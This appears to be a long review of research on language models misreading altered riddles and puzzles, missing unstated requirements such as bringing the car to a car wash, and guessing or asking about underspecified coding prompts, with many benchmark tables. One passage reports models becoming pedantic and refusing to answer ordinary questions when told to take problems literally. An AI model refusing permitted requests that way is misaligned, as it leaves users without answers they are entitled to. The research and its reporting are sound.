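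Only some of these failures are misreadings. A model that puts four typos in a sentence instead of three has only miscounted. In one of the multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4 worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that this wasn't among the options, and picked 45. It had understood the problem but wrongly assumed that it had to choose one of the options.

Instructional induction is the type that most closely resembles the altered puzzles. In one question, Abby and Bob run along a 400-metre path at different speeds until they reach the end, and the model has to say how far each ran. Another question states that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, adds figures for drag and acceleration, and then asks for the car's weight. Claude Opus 4 set up an equation of motion and answered 91 kilograms.

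Reasoning generally helped on Inverse IFEval, which seems to contradict Jang and colleagues. But many of the benchmark's eight types impose requirements that a model can check its draft against, and such checks don't help a model that has started on the wrong problem. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 47% to 40% on the English induction questions but rose from 58% to 63% on the Chinese ones, so it is still unclear whether reasoning makes a model more likely to replace the task in the prompt with a familiar one.

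The Qwen3.5 experiments of Farajidizaji and Raina show most clearly that skill at a task is separate from following an unusual instruction. When they asked for the sentiment of short social-media posts, all five sizes of the model were right 88% to 90% of the time. When they asked for the *opposite* sentiment, the smallest model still gave the true one for 96% of the posts it had labelled correctly, while the largest did so for only 3%.

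The improvement isn't steady, though. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the true sentiment 57% of the time when told to reverse it, compared with 33% for the 4-billion model. The 9-billion model's rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings of the instruction, so it must have obeyed some of them nearly always and others hardly ever. For this task, the researchers compared only the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" as the first word of the answer, with reasoning off. With reasoning on, a model might have corrected its first reaction.

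### Alice's brothers and sisters

A fourth group of problems often comes up in the same discussions but supports a different conclusion. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. They gave each model four versions of the problem that differed only in the two numbers, and repeated each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. It averaged 48%, compared with 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 59% for GPT-4o.

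The models probably understood the question but had no stable method for answering it. A model that consistently misread it as "How many sisters does Alice have?" would answer M and be wrong whatever the numbers were, rather than being nearly perfect with one pair of numbers and hopeless with the next. The task is also the same in every version, so there is no altered condition to overlook. The numbers may still have affected how the models read the question, and asking the models to restate it might help settle this.

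Control questions with the same opening ruled out some simpler causes. The models did well with all the numbers when asked how many siblings Alice had or how many girls there were in total, so they could handle both the family relations and the addition.

Training on the problem made performance look stable, but the improvement did not generalize. After Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples from the template, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on a slightly different problem that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Reasoning models did better on average but remained erratic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500 but 59% on a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings. The weakness seems to have shrunk in the strongest models since then. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in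 14 ways. Frontier models mostly handled the changes, while open-weight models lost up to 55% of their accuracy on average.

### The argument from learned patterns

The usual explanation for the riddles and altered puzzles is that training ties a kind of prompt so strongly to a kind of answer that the model produces the answer whenever the prompt looks right. The argument has four premises:

1. *The prompt states a task that differs from the familiar one.* This is plainly true of the cowboy and the rabbits. It is less clear for a prompt that contradicts itself after the alteration.
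2. *The model can do the stated task.* No current model has trouble adding three days to Friday. On Inverse IFEval, when Zhang and colleagues kept the best of 32 attempts at each question, four of five models scored around 90% or higher.
3. *The wrong answers are answers to the familiar task.* Accuracy alone can't establish this, so the rabbit trace is better evidence than the error rates in the table. The invented tricks in the riddle experiment are better still, because the researchers classified every response.
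4. *The better a model knows the familiar task, the more often it fails the altered one.* Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and measured how closely it could reproduce the rest. The more of a riddle a model had memorised, the likelier it was to solve that riddle (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no relationship) and the less likely to solve the altered twin (0.76).

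The memorisation result is the strongest part of the case. A weak model or a confusing riddle would tend to lower both scores, whereas here one rose and the other fell. But the result doesn't show that the model failed to notice the change. The model could have noticed and concluded that the user had misremembered a famous riddle, which it could do only if it knew the riddle.

### Isn't it reasonable to assume a typo?

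*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alters a schoolbook problem about two cars that start 300 kilometres apart. In the original, the cars drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. A teacher given the altered version by a pupil would probably suspect a copying error, since the question assumes that the cars meet. The most helpful reply would point out the apparent error and answer both versions.

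The objection is much weaker for the Tower of Hanoi. Nobody types "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident.

If models are correcting supposed typos, they should stop when told that there are none. Yan and colleagues tested this with 158 pairs of Chinese problems. The early 2025 models they tested averaged about 73% on the originals and 21% on the altered versions. When the prompt guaranteed that the problem was correct and told the model to take it literally, the average on the altered versions rose only to 26%. OpenAI's o1 improved more, from 30% to 41%. With the guarantee, some models also became pedantic about the original problems and refused, for instance, to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

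This test probably understates the role of typo correction. Thirty-two of the altered problems had no solution, and assuring the model that such a problem is correct encourages it to find a solution anyway. In a similar test by Jang and colleagues, the best of three hints raised Qwen3-32B's score from 30% to 43% on the altered AIME problems and from 31% to 41% on the altered MATH500 problems. That closes between a fifth and a third of the gap with its scores on the original problems. So typo correction explains some of these failures, but most persist when the prompt rules it out.

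Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that a prompt that looks like a riddle nearly always needs a trick, so it is sensible to look for one. They answer that the model still hasn't checked whether this particular prompt needs one. That seems right, particularly as checking takes so little effort here.

### How much this matters outside the laboratory

All the error rates above come from prompts that researchers designed to provoke the error, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary conversations. Few people ask chatbots questions like the one about infertile rabbits. Zhang and colleagues say their instructions aren't meant to be useful, and compare them to the questions in an IQ test.

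There is some evidence from medical ethics, a more serious field. Researchers led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, changed details in well-known cases. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports that models such as ChatGPT-o1 sometimes missed the change and usually went back to the well-known answer. These cases were also artificial, but a doctor could easily meet a patient who fits a textbook case in all but one respect. A contract that follows a standard template except for one clause poses the same risk. So does asking whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, because the question invites a stock answer about short distances, although that prompt leaves the deciding condition unstated.

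The evidence is also ageing. Most of the altered puzzles date from 2025, and the newest riddle results are for models from early 2026 with reasoning switched off. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), at least one of nine more recent models, among them GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 72 of 75 ordinary riddles. But a model would probably score highly on ordinary riddles whether it read them carefully or had memorised them.

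## Conditions the prompt leaves unsaid

An altered riddle contains everything the model needs, but everyday requests leave out a great deal because people expect the listener to fill in the obvious. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, although he needed to have the car with him to wash it there.

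The goal of washing the car implies that the car must be brought along. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models for Opper, a company that sells access to them through a single service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. When asked once, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. When asked ten times, only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose to drive seven times out of ten, and 33 models never did.

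Most of the wrong answers explained that walking such a short distance saves time and fuel, which would be good advice for someone who didn't need the car at the destination. But the reasons didn't always match the choices. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving at its first attempt, arguing that producing food for a walker pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It repeated the argument in ten later attempts but chose walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might need the car, but still chose walking. So a model's choice alone doesn't prove whether it considered that the car has to be at the wash.

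### The pull of a short distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the distance and the goal each contribute to the answer. Since releasing the paper in March 2026, they have added experiments from July and dropped or weakened several claims.

They gave seven open-weight models the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

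s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 2.2, or odds of about nine to one in favour of walking. Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop. The right answer for the coffee shop changes from walking to driving as the distance grows, while for the car wash it is "drive" at every distance.

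In fact, the two curves had nearly the same shape. This table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive:

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

When the car needed washing, every model favored driving at shorter distances than it otherwise did. But the goal only shifted their preferences, and distance still decided the answer for six of the seven models. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which always preferred to drive to the car wash, did so less strongly when the distance was short. It was right because the shift was large enough to make it favor driving at every distance.

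These scores are a crude measure of the model's preference before it has written any reasoning. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B prefers walking to get a coffee even when the distance is 100 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B did well here but chose to drive in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and required a reason.

Some unstated requirements are strong enough to determine most models' answers. When asked how to get a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance. Five of six rejected a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service, however large the saving.

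In the March version of their paper, Li and colleagues claimed that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. They had calculated this by altering each phrase and measuring how much the score changed. In the latest version, the ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and on whether they blank out a phrase, make it vaguer or reverse its meaning, so they now use it only as a rough ranking. They have also stopped drawing conclusions from a test in which they made the name of a nearby business sound more and more suitable for repairing a tyre. The last business named was a petrol station with a car care centre, which might well repair tyres, but the test counted it as a wrong answer.

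### Couches and lamps

The March version also reported that no model scored above 75% on a new set of 500 prompts, only some of which had a hidden requirement. On the main prompts with a hidden requirement, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly ten times out of ten in 84.5% of cases. Some of the prompts were faulty. In one, the user asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash near their front door without mentioning that the car needed washing, yet "drive" was the only answer counted as correct.

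The latest version relies instead on 100 pairs of almost identical prompts. In one pair, the user is moving a couch in one prompt and a lamp in the other. The couch is too heavy to carry, so the user needs a vehicle for it but not for the lamp. Five people rated each prompt. A pair stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed on the preferred action for each prompt, and the two prompts had different preferred actions.

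Ten models answered every prompt seven times. Let pA be the share of answers that choose the more demanding action, such as taking a vehicle, when the requirement applies (the couch). Let pR be the share that choose the same action when the requirement is gone (the lamp). Li and colleagues call the difference *selectivity*:

S = pA − pR

For Claude Opus 4.6, this is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and for GPT-5.4 it is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The table adds some comparisons, with selectivity calculated before rounding:

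| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| A program that always picks the demanding action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row shows why accuracy on the couch half alone is misleading. A program that recommended a vehicle for everything would get a perfect score on that half without considering what the user wanted to move. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the couch half but fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 pairs, its usual answer to the second prompt suited only the first. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in 29 pairs and missed the requirement in another eight. All ten models applied absent requirements more often than the raters did.

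The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs were kept. Selectivity also treats the two errors as equally bad, but most users would consider one worse. Driving to collect a lamp wastes a little petrol, while walking to fetch a couch defeats the purpose of the trip. A cautious model may therefore be more useful than its selectivity suggests, though its success with couches isn't evidence that it worked out what the task required.

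Real misses were concentrated in the 16 pairs where, as with the car wash, something has to be present at the destination. The average pA for these pairs was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. When the user wanted new tyres fitted across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

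### Prompts that seem to help

An obvious remedy is to have the model list what the goal requires before it answers, but the results are mixed. In March, Li and colleagues reported that this raised the scores of two out of three models by 6 to 9 percentage points. A July test with the paired prompts was much less encouraging. It tried three additions to the prompt on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal down into steps and resources. Of the 12 comparisons, all registered in advance, only one showed a reliable improvement, with DeepSeek R1's selectivity rising by 0.04 when it broke down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

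Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's pR by 0.05 but left its pA almost unchanged, because it was already high. A fourth addition, analysed separately, asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the prompt was unavailable. With this addition, DeepSeek R1's pR rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its pA barely moved, so a developer who measured only pA would have missed the problem.

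The gains reported in March also differ by type of prompt. Listing conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. On prompts with a hidden requirement, however, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came largely from prompts where the requirement had been removed. GPT-5.4 improved on both types, so the method may still help some models with some kinds of question. The two sets of prompts differ in too many ways to show why the results disagree.

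Automatic grading can also distort the results. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers under two sets of instructions. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades always matched those of a simple program. When they also described the requirement that the pair of questions was about, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on questions without that requirement, as if it still applied.

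This casts doubt on a companion paper by three of the same researchers, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). It found that the same four additions made models apply absent requirements far more often, with average increases of 0.42 to 0.48. However, a language model graded all of those answers, and one table contains an impossible accuracy of −2%. In July, when a program read the choices directly, most changes were below 0.05. The July figures are more trustworthy, and they suggest that these additions usually have little effect in either direction.

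### Is the question itself unclear?

According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, many people on social media blamed the user for giving too little information in the prompt. The human results offer some support for this. When the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people for Opper, 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others probably tapped a button without thinking, but some may have imagined a different errand, such as checking the queue. Li and colleagues also left their own car-wash scenario out of the 100 pairs because it failed their checks with human raters even after a rewrite. The fault may have been in either half of the pair, but the question is clearly a weaker test than its popularity suggests.

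Ambiguity still can't be the main explanation. If models were unsure where the car was, telling them should solve the problem. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user profile with the car's model, its location and where it was parked. The model's success rate rose from 0% to only 30%. It reached 85% without the profile when the model was instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Each condition had only 20 attempts, and driving was always the right answer, so part of the gain could be a general bias towards driving. Even so, the profile's small effect is hard to explain if missing information was the problem.

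The paired prompts are stronger evidence because at least four out of five raters agreed on each answer, and the models still missed more than a quarter of the requirements for something to be present.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. That doesn't fit Wunderlich's results very well, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, answered correctly every time and Sonar Reasoning Pro never did. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from Reddit. A model that answers it correctly today may only have memorised the answer, much as earlier models had memorised riddles.

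### What BrainBench explains and what it leaves out

As with the altered riddles, the usual explanation is a habit learned in training. Tang (2026) makes this case in *BrainBench*, using 100 short questions in 20 categories. The category closest to the car wash question includes returning a rental car to an office across the street and getting a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on it, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 73% for Claude Opus 4.6. Tang argues that the models know a boat has to be at the dock for repairs, but they associate short distances with walking so strongly that they don't use that knowledge.

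This explanation fits the distance curves well, but it is incomplete because it predicts errors in only one direction. When the requirement is removed, the habit leads to the right answer, so a model that only followed the habit should do very well. Yet the ten models in Li and colleagues' test still picked the more demanding action 12% to 39% of the time. The models must also have a second tendency, perhaps to choose whichever option seems safer or more thorough. BrainBench can't detect this tendency because it scores each question on its own.

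Tang's study has no human baseline, and its samples are small. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model for 100 questions imply three. A category with five questions therefore has 15 answers, so the apparent drop of 6.7 percentage points when Claude Opus 4.6 used extended reasoning on the physical questions was a difference of one answer.

### Noticing a requirement without acting on it

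In more recent tests, models often mention the requirement and then ignore it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's experiment, reports the results of giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same structured instructions and the car-wash question. When the instructions stood alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts and explained each time that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with the first prompt and six of 20 with the second. Seven answers with the second prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

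Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests included many figures that could lead a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed, these rates are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use. Failures became more common as the number of irrelevant figures rose.

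Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after noticing the impossibility, but this figure leaves out the cases where it noticed and properly refused. Including them lowers the rate to roughly 60%, which is still high. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge. When four models were asked about the same facts without the surrounding task, they gave sound answers in more than 90% of the cases where they had previously noticed the problem and complied anyway. Telling models to check feasibility first helped considerably, but Wu and colleagues tried this only on impossible requests. The lamp results suggest also testing whether it makes models reject possible ones.

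Models from autumn 2026 show the same gap on a more serious task. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had them write programs to predict risk in settings such as child welfare, and checked whether the programs predicted the right thing. In one child-welfare task without hints, the results over 30 runs were:

| Model | Mentioned the issue | Built the right target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 0 |
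| GPT-6 Sol | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0 |

When the prompt supplied more context, all five models built the right target in all 30 runs, so they clearly had the ability. Claude Opus 5.5 usually succeeded without the added context, so the requirement was at least possible to infer. A model that describes the issue correctly and then builds something else has arguably failed at execution, but that distinction doesn't matter to a user who runs the program without reading the explanation.

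Spelling out requirements also has a large effect in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how models respond when a user's preferences don't settle what to do. GPT-6 Astra's share of accepted answers rose from 51% to 94% when the prompt stated what the answer had to contain. This is weaker evidence about implied requirements, because many of the rejected answers contained the right decision and lacked only details that the checking program required. A competent human might have left out some of the same details.

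## Missing information: guessing or asking

Readers can infer some of the information missing from a prompt. For example, anyone who knows what a car wash is for can work out that the car has to be there. But the prompt "Write a function to sort a list of elements" is underspecified, because readers can't tell from it whether the order should be ascending or descending. A model that picks the unwanted order hasn't misread the prompt, and whoever wrote it shares the blame. The model can guess silently, guess and state its assumption, or ask.

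### How far guessing gets

Guessing matters most to developers, who write one prompt and rely on it in thousands of conversations. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel adviser whose prompt sets a friendly tone and rules out bookings but never mentions visas. The researchers tested 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. These came from published prompts, a model's suggestions and mistakes in models' answers, and at least one of three people had considered each one important. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

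On average, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases they still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and lowest, at 22.9%, for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

When a prompt leaves out a requirement, a model may meet it out of habit rather than by guessing what the developer wants. For example, a model that opens every explanation with a summary will satisfy a developer who wants summaries. Such habits can change without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Across several updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated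 requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

Stating every requirement can also lead a model to miss some. GPT-4o and Llama met 98.7% of requirements when each requirement was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Some requirements clashed, but the models seem to have overlooked others because there were so many. For instance, GPT-4o became 81 percentage points less likely to use analogies and examples.

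Developers still have reason to state what they want. The drop is relative to a prompt with a single requirement, whereas a developer with 19 requirements has to choose between stating them all and leaving some out. Leaving a requirement out caused an average drop of 22.6 points, more than crowding caused in either model. It is safer to shorten a prompt by omitting what the model does anyway. Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state for Llama, which cut the prompts to roughly half their length. The share of all requirements met rose by 3.8 points, mostly because of the product descriptions. Since the procedure relies on one model's default behavior, a developer would need to run it again after each update.

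### Can models tell that a prompt is unclear?

A model that recognised unclear prompts could ask questions only about those. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in seven models that are now old, including GPT-4 and versions of Code Llama and Qwen2.5. The study used short Python exercises from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, which include tests of whether a program is correct. GPT-4 rewrote the exercise descriptions to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and five researchers checked the results.

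In one exercise, the task is to calculate the volume of a triangular prism. When the description left out "triangular", a model wrote a function that required the user to supply the area of the base. When the prism was described as a three-sided form stretched across a distance, the model calculated only the area of a triangle. This second error is arguably a misreading, since the prompt did mention the stretching.

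These are the shares of HumanEval exercises that three of the models got right:

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| Code Llama 34B | 50.0% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 4.9% |

The last column is weak evidence about the models. A contradictory description contains requirements that no program can meet together, and the tests accept only what the original description required, so a careful programmer would often fail too. It is more worrying that most of the failures were silent. With ambiguous descriptions, 65% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error but gave wrong results.

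Larbi and colleagues then showed the models 300 original and 300 altered descriptions and asked whether each was clear. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for random guessing. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.47. With equal numbers of clear and unclear descriptions, a score of 0.47 means that about 73% of the answers were correct, if the model made both kinds of mistake equally often. The true figure may be slightly higher, because some of the original MBPP descriptions are unclear too.

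### Looking for disagreement

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, avoid asking the model for its opinion of the prompt. They assume that a clear description leads a model to write programs that behave alike, even if the code differs, while an unclear one leads to programs that behave differently. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs for the task, and a program makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
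2. The model writes several programs from the same description, with enough randomness for them to differ.
3. The system runs every program on every input. If the outputs all match, it returns one of the programs and asks nothing.
4. If they don't match, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what the programs disagree about and turns that into questions for the user.
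5. The system adds the questions and answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

For the sorting request, some programs would return 1, 2, 3 and others would return 3, 2, 1, so the user would get a question about the order.

The method flagged 140 of the 427 exercises in a hand-checked version of MBPP and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and GPT-4's success rate over all 427 exercises rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The gain is probably larger than it would be in practice. The participants hadn't come up with the exercises, so the researchers showed them test cases with the expected results, and their answers could reveal exactly what the marking required. Some of the 140 exercises may also have been clear already, since programs can disagree because one of them has a bug.

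### When every attempt makes the same wrong guess

The method also fails if the model always makes the same guess. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that this happens often. Exercise 294 of MBPP asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, the answer could be 7.5, the largest number; 5, the largest whole number; or "pear", which comes last if everything is sorted as text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote programs that return the largest number, but the tests require the largest whole number. Since the programs all agree, ClarifyGPT's check would not lead to a question.

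Richter and Papadakis call this *semantic collapse*. Let d be a description and I(d) the set of programs that fit it, including P*, the one the user wants. Two programs belong to the same group if they give the same output for every input in a test set T, that is, if P(x) = P′(x) for all x in T. Let supp(d) be the set of groups the model produces when it answers d repeatedly. The model has collapsed if

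|supp(d)| = 1, although |I(d)| > 1.

The collapse is *benign* if the one remaining group contains P* and *detrimental* if it doesn't. Nobody can tell which has happened from the outputs alone.

To estimate the rates, they sampled ten programs per exercise from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, and counted a collapse as detrimental if all ten behaved alike and none passed the tests. With the original descriptions, detrimental collapses occurred on 10% to 16% of MBPP exercises, depending on the model, and on 18% to 32% of problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems. On HumanEval, the rate was a little over 3%. With the MBPP descriptions that Larbi and colleagues had deliberately degraded, it was between 23% and 55%.

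The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini. The last three columns show how often its programs were correct when it answered the degraded prompt directly, when it could first ask questions as ClarifyGPT does, and when it had the original prompt. A language model that knew the intended program simulated the user.

| Degraded prompts | Detrimental collapse, original prompt | Detrimental collapse, degraded prompt | Correct, no questions | Correct, with questions | Correct, original prompt |
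|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

The LiveCodeBench figures are the weakest evidence of wrong guesses. The count isn't limited to descriptions with more than one reading, so it includes clear problems on which the model makes the same mistake ten times. Competition problems are hard, and degrading their descriptions hardly changed the rate, so most of that 32% probably reflects a lack of ability. The MBPP figures are much better evidence, because the rate at least doubled when only the descriptions got worse. Even there, "detrimental" means only that the program failed the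 tests. Returning the largest number from a mixed list is a sensible choice that many programmers would have made.

Disagreement between programs is therefore still a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct. GPT-4.1 mini's ten programs behaved alike on 50.3% of the ambiguous MBPP prompts. They were alike and wrong on 23.0% of the prompts, nearly half of the cases where they agreed. SpecFix, which uses disagreements to repair the description instead of asking about it, also misses errors that all the programs share.

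Asking questions recovered about 40% of the loss on the ambiguous and incomplete MBPP prompts, and 90% on HumanEval, where the descriptions include worked examples. It didn't recover more partly because the model can only ask about differences between the programs it has generated. If two wrong programs differ in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists, and the more basic mistake goes uncorrected.

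Sampling more programs helps, but it soon gets expensive. If a model chooses a second reading 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten programs will all miss it. To be 95% sure that any other behaviour would appear less than 1% of the time, one needs about 300 programs (log 0.05 / log 0.99), all behaving alike. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for 378 MBPP exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one program per exercise.

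### What a question is worth

Let p be the probability that a guess is wrong, L what a wrong guess costs the user, c the cost of answering a question, and r the probability that the result is still wrong after the answer. Guessing has an expected cost of pL and asking one of c + rL, so asking is better when

c < (p − r)L.

Suppose the user from the earlier example attaches two safety reviews of the ferry operator and asks for a summary of "this report". If the model guesses, it will pick the newer review, which is right 80% of the time. A summary of the wrong review wastes ten minutes. Answering a question takes the user one minute, and the model still has a 2% chance of summarizing the wrong review afterward. The user therefore loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes if the model guesses and 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2 minutes if it asks, so the model should ask. If the guess were right 90% of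 the time, the average loss from guessing would be only 1 minute, slightly less than from asking.

It is often best to guess and say so. If the summary begins "This covers the 2026 review", a user who meant the other one will notice at once and may lose three minutes instead of ten. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than for either alternative. But this only works if the user reads the note before relying on the result and the work is quick to redo, so it would be little use in an email that the model has already sent. A one-minute question is worthwhile before a programming job that would waste five hours if it went wrong, even if asking lowers the risk of error by only a third of a percentage point.

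ClarifyGPT asked about 400 questions (140 × 2.85), and with real answers to them GPT-4 solved 42 more exercises, so each extra correct program took nine or ten questions. If each answer takes half a minute, the questions were worth asking only if a wrong program would have wasted more than about five minutes.

The hard part is estimating p, because a model can make the same wrong guess every time.

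### Do coding agents ask?

A wrong guess by a coding agent, which reads and edits a whole project over many steps, does more harm than one by a model that writes a single function. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from real bug reports and tested whether agents notice what is missing, ask a good question and use the answer. Agents that interacted with a simulated user performed up to 74% better than agents that couldn't. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*.)

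Several tests from 2026 withhold information from a task and check whether the model asks for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators hide three to five pieces of critical information per task, and the agent gets an answer only if its question directly targets one of them. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems and recorded the question that would recover each detail. The model must either ask one question or submit its program.

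Their main score rewards early questions. A useful question in round i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the total is divided by the most the model could have earned in that number of rounds. If one detail is missing and the model asks about it in the second round, it scores 1/log₂3, or 0.63. A model that asks about one of three missing details and then stops gets full marks, so a second score penalises models that ask for too many or too few rounds.

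Fang and colleagues tested six models and found that reasoning improved their programs but hardly helped them spot missing details. The models that wrote the best code weren't necessarily good at asking for those details, and all six did much worse when several were missing. So the weakness that Larbi and colleagues found in older models was still present in mid-2026.

The most realistic of these tests is also the most recent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request, puts as many questions as it likes to a simulated client, and then has to build the software without further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every acceptance test. Two of the nine models also did the tasks without a client, and with the full requirements from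 the start:

| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine with questions, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%.

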